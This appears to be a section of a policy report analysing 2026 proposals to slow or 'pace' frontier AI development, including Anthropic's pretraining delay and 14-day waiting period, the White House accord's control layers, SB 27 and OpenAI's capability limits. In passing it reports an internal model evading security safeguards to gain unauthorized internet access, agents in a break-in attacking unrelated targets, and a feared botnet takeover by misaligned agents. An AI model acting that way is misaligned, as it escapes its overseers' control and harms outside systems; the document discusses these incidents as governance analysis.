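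How well flexible rules work therefore depends on the people enforcing them. If the AI Office's safety unit stays near 40 people, the office will probably have to let companies define the state of the art. The code would nominally stay up to date, but companies would only have to keep doing what they already do. A regulator with so few staff would do better with more fixed rules, such as minimum testing times and a required schedule for light tests, even though it would have to replace some of the rules every few years.

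## Slowing capability work so that safety can catch up

Laws or the companies themselves could also set the pace of capability work directly. Before 2026, though, the leading companies had done little to slow down beyond the conditional pauses in their safety frameworks.

### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later.

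The idea returned in 2026, this time from inside the companies. On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that models might design and train their own successors within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause.

In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Its main request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, a much smaller request than the one in the 2023 letter.

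People disagreed about what "pacing" meant. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Another participant supported pacing but had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing more exactly as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get built in a given country or worldwide.

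OpenAI has twice had to slow down because of its own failures. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI paused training over the July break-in at Hugging Face, then in September delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

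### Amodei's September essay

A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive joined the calls for a slowdown with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

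Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would host embedded evaluators. Second, AI developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

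Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

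This is a good argument about alignment research, but it leaves out another use of a pause. The 2023 letter called for laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, with independent audits. That work didn't depend on more capable models, and it would have been useful by 2026, when OpenAI's embedded evaluators began work without shared standards.

According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman replied that he supported independent auditors and shared standards, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. Altman also told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

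### The White House accord

On September 29, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

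1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

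The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them whether or not that happened.

None of the four layers limits the pace of development. A company could double its rate of progress and still comply, as long as its controls and audits kept working. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's indirect effect on pace could be larger, because a board committee that takes its job seriously might delay a training run until the company fixes a problem. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

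The accord is also weaker than Amodei's first step. An outside auditor who visits once a year and reads the documents a company selects would seem to satisfy the third layer, but would see much less than an embedded evaluator.

### What Anthropic announced on November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei moved from general arguments to specific delays.

| Measure | What it holds back | What can continue | When it ends |
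| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release pause | General release of new advanced models | Sales of current models, internal use of new ones | When Anthropic judges its safeguards ready |
| Pretraining delay | Initial training of the next model | Work on existing models | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Safety research with the new model, capability research with older ones | 14 days after training |

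Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next frontier Claude model in November but delayed it by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January wasn't good enough.

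The reasoning is close to that of the original Responsible Scaling Policy, although Anthropic had dropped most of that policy's conditions nine months earlier. But the original policy described the required security in advance, so outsiders could check the company's conduct against it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparable standard for restarting in January.

Anthropic's waiting period is more original. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

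The wait applies only to capability research, so safety researchers could get each new model two weeks before capability researchers do. That would help safety research progress slightly faster relative to capability research with each one. But some work is hard to classify as safety or capability research. If an engineer uses the new model to make experiments run faster, both safety and capability teams benefit, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to allow that work during the wait.

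### Proposed speed limits in law

Amodei wants Congress to make similar measures mandatory. The proposed legislation would require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators. It would also include two ways to slow development.

One proposal is a longer version of Anthropic's waiting period. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Amodei compared this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

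A second proposal is a rule that would block training or deployment when a model reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would turn the main idea of the early safety frameworks into law, so a company could no longer drop the condition when it became inconvenient.

A waiting period is easy to understand and enforce, but it ends on schedule even if the company has just found something alarming. The blocking rule would keep a dangerous model on hold for as long as necessary, but someone has to define the thresholds and decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and saturated tests make both difficult. A law could combine the two, with a minimum wait for every frontier model and a longer one for any model that fails its assessment.

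*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a hash of each model version, so that the auditor knows when the testing period began. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so changing the weights changes the hash. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps starting at 10 and rising to 90. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if the company needed a corrected model to stop one that was already doing damage.

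annawang decided against also blocking further training during the wait. Companies would then have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate while training was on hold, so the next run could produce a bigger jump.

A bill of this kind has now reached a state legislature. On December 8, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would apply from April 2027 to developers spending more than $1 billion a year on frontier research:

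- A cap on the share of a developer's computing power that goes to frontier AI research and development, including experiments and the running of AI agents.
- A wait after any change to a model's weights, during which the developer can train, test or sell the model, or use it for safety and security, but can't use it to automate AI research.

The cap would limit the computing power a developer can use for frontier research, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge set a minimum for alignment. The developer would decide how to use the rest and might simply serve more customers. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

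The prospects for a federal AI law may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly. Amodei argues that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further, which would allow bills like SB 27.

### OpenAI's proposal

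Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. They want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

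To measure progress, OpenAI favors perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ positions is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

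Perplexity has some advantages as a shared measure of capability, since it is easy to compute and doesn't saturate the way a test with a fixed set of questions does. But to compare scores, companies would have to use the same secret text and adjust for differences in how their models divide text into pieces. Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous, because tools and later training can turn a good predictor into a much more capable agent without improving its predictions. Models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity alone can't show how far a model is ahead of people in anything else.

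OpenAI suggests basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more closely tied to risk. That threshold may be close, because models can already solve fairly long problems without writing down their reasoning.

Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes the text so far, but a company that publicly accepts the principle will find it harder to oppose a specific limit if a regulator later proposes one.

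### How much time the delays buy

At METR's November pace, with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would change by these amounts during each delay.

| Length of the delay | Growth in time horizon | What a 27-hour horizon would become |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 1.09 times | 30 hours |
| Six weeks | 1.30 times | 35 hours |
| 60 days | 1.46 times | 39 hours |
| 90 days | 1.77 times | 48 hours |

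The figures are useful for comparing the delays with the pace of the field, but they don't measure the benefit of waiting. They are based on the assumption that everyone keeps working at the usual speed, although a delay is meant to slow at least one company, and they contain no information about safety. A six-week delay might prevent the theft of a model if a security team uses it to fix a serious weakness, but even a 90-day delay achieves nothing if the company doesn't use the time.

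Nor does a delay of six weeks hold a company's capability work back by six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their algorithms before pretraining starts. In the policy's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient, which over six weeks comes to

$$3^{6/52} \approx 1.14$$

The delayed run could begin in January with algorithms about 14% more efficient than those available in November, and the model could be slightly better than the one Anthropic would have trained on time. Moving 100 people out of capability work should reduce this effect.

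The waiting period loses even more of its nominal length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose research goes $r$ times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of $w$ days, the team still does work that would have taken $w/r$ days with the new model, so the wait costs it only

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

days of research at the faster pace.

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
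| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait slows research more as $r$ rises, so Amodei's comparison with a control rod is apt. It hardly matters while each model is a modest improvement, and it matters most when a new model would speed up research dramatically. The wait also limits how often one model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a company could repeat that cycle at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, and only about four times with a 90-day wait. A limit of 26 would not slow today's pace, since even the quick step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 took two and a half months.

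Gould and Bostock added the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might progress to superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because they add up over several generations of AI models. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not delay superintelligence by the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Their numbers depend on one speculative forecast, but the effect is small because companies continue working with a model that is only slightly behind, and that reason doesn't depend on the forecast's details.

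### What has to be true for a delay to help

A company has to spend the time on safety. Anthropic's staff transfer is the best evidence that it means to. A hundred people working for six weeks amounts to

$$100 \times \frac{6}{52} \approx 11.5$$

person-years, and 100 people is about a sixth of the technical safety researchers McAleese counted in the entire field in 2025. Some of them will need much of the six weeks to learn the new work, so the transfer will do more good if it outlasts the delay. Some tasks also can't fit into the time. Anthropic's own target for most of its long list of security improvements is July 2027.

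The 14-day waiting period is even shorter. It includes ten working days, half the time that is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code. Evaluators might find a problem, but the company would have little chance to fix it before the wait ended. A 60-day wait would leave several weeks for repairs.

Competitors also must not cancel out the delay. Unless they slow down too, one company can't delay the frontier by more than its lead. If the leading company is two months ahead, waiting six weeks delays the frontier by six weeks, but waiting six months delays it by only two months, because the next company then overtakes it. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic can't delay the frontier by much more than that alone.

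Finally, a pause has to be verifiable. Anthropic announced the postponement after it had begun, and outsiders can't see when a company starts training or what it originally planned. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using a public promise as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably report it.

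Records would be much better evidence than a whistleblower's account. METR's staff at Anthropic could compare the training schedule from before the decision with logs of how the company used its chips, and publish whether both fit the announcement. They could also check whether anyone used a new model for capability research during its first 14 days. In September, Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, so asking them to verify this one would be a natural first step.

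### Arguments against pacing

Some critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe response is to stop. Häggström initially thought Amodei's September proposal would slow the car to 50 km/h, but revised that figure to 85 km/h after reading about the 14-day wait. Häggström optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude before the critical point, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

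Whether one company should stop by itself depends on what the others would do. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the StanislavKrym post, illustrated Anthropic's position with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping alone makes the outcome worse. But suppose that stopping might persuade everyone else to stop, and that this would raise the chance to 95%. Stopping is then the better choice if the probability $q$ of persuading the others satisfies

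$$0.95q + 0.6(1-q) > 0.8$$

which means $q$ has to be above about 57%. Few people would put it that high today. A law could raise it a great deal, and this is a strong reason for a company that believes such numbers to campaign for one. The argument has an obvious weakness, though. Every developer can claim that the world is safer with itself in the lead, and a 20% chance of disaster would be unacceptable in almost any other industry.

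Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the delays. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract employees and customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. This works best when Anthropic leads, but staying in the lead also pushes others to go faster. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate" and notes that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Amodei acknowledges the tension and replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead. Mowshowitz says it has done so only some of the time.

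Others suspect self-interest. Fudan University's commentary pointed out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A company near the front would benefit if everyone else had to slow down. The November measures, however, restrict only Anthropic. Investors didn't seem to mind them, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise could have many causes, but it doesn't support the idea that a company can't afford a six-week delay.

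The most common argument against any American slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei rejects a full pause for this reason, writing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Amodei also estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Both writers support tighter controls on chip exports. Better security also protects the lead, because a rival that steals a model's weights catches up immediately.

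These replies are convincing for delays of weeks or a few months, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, which is longer than the lead itself. A delay that long would require China to slow down too, or export controls strong enough to hold it back. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but verifying that neither country is secretly training a more powerful model would take much more cooperation.
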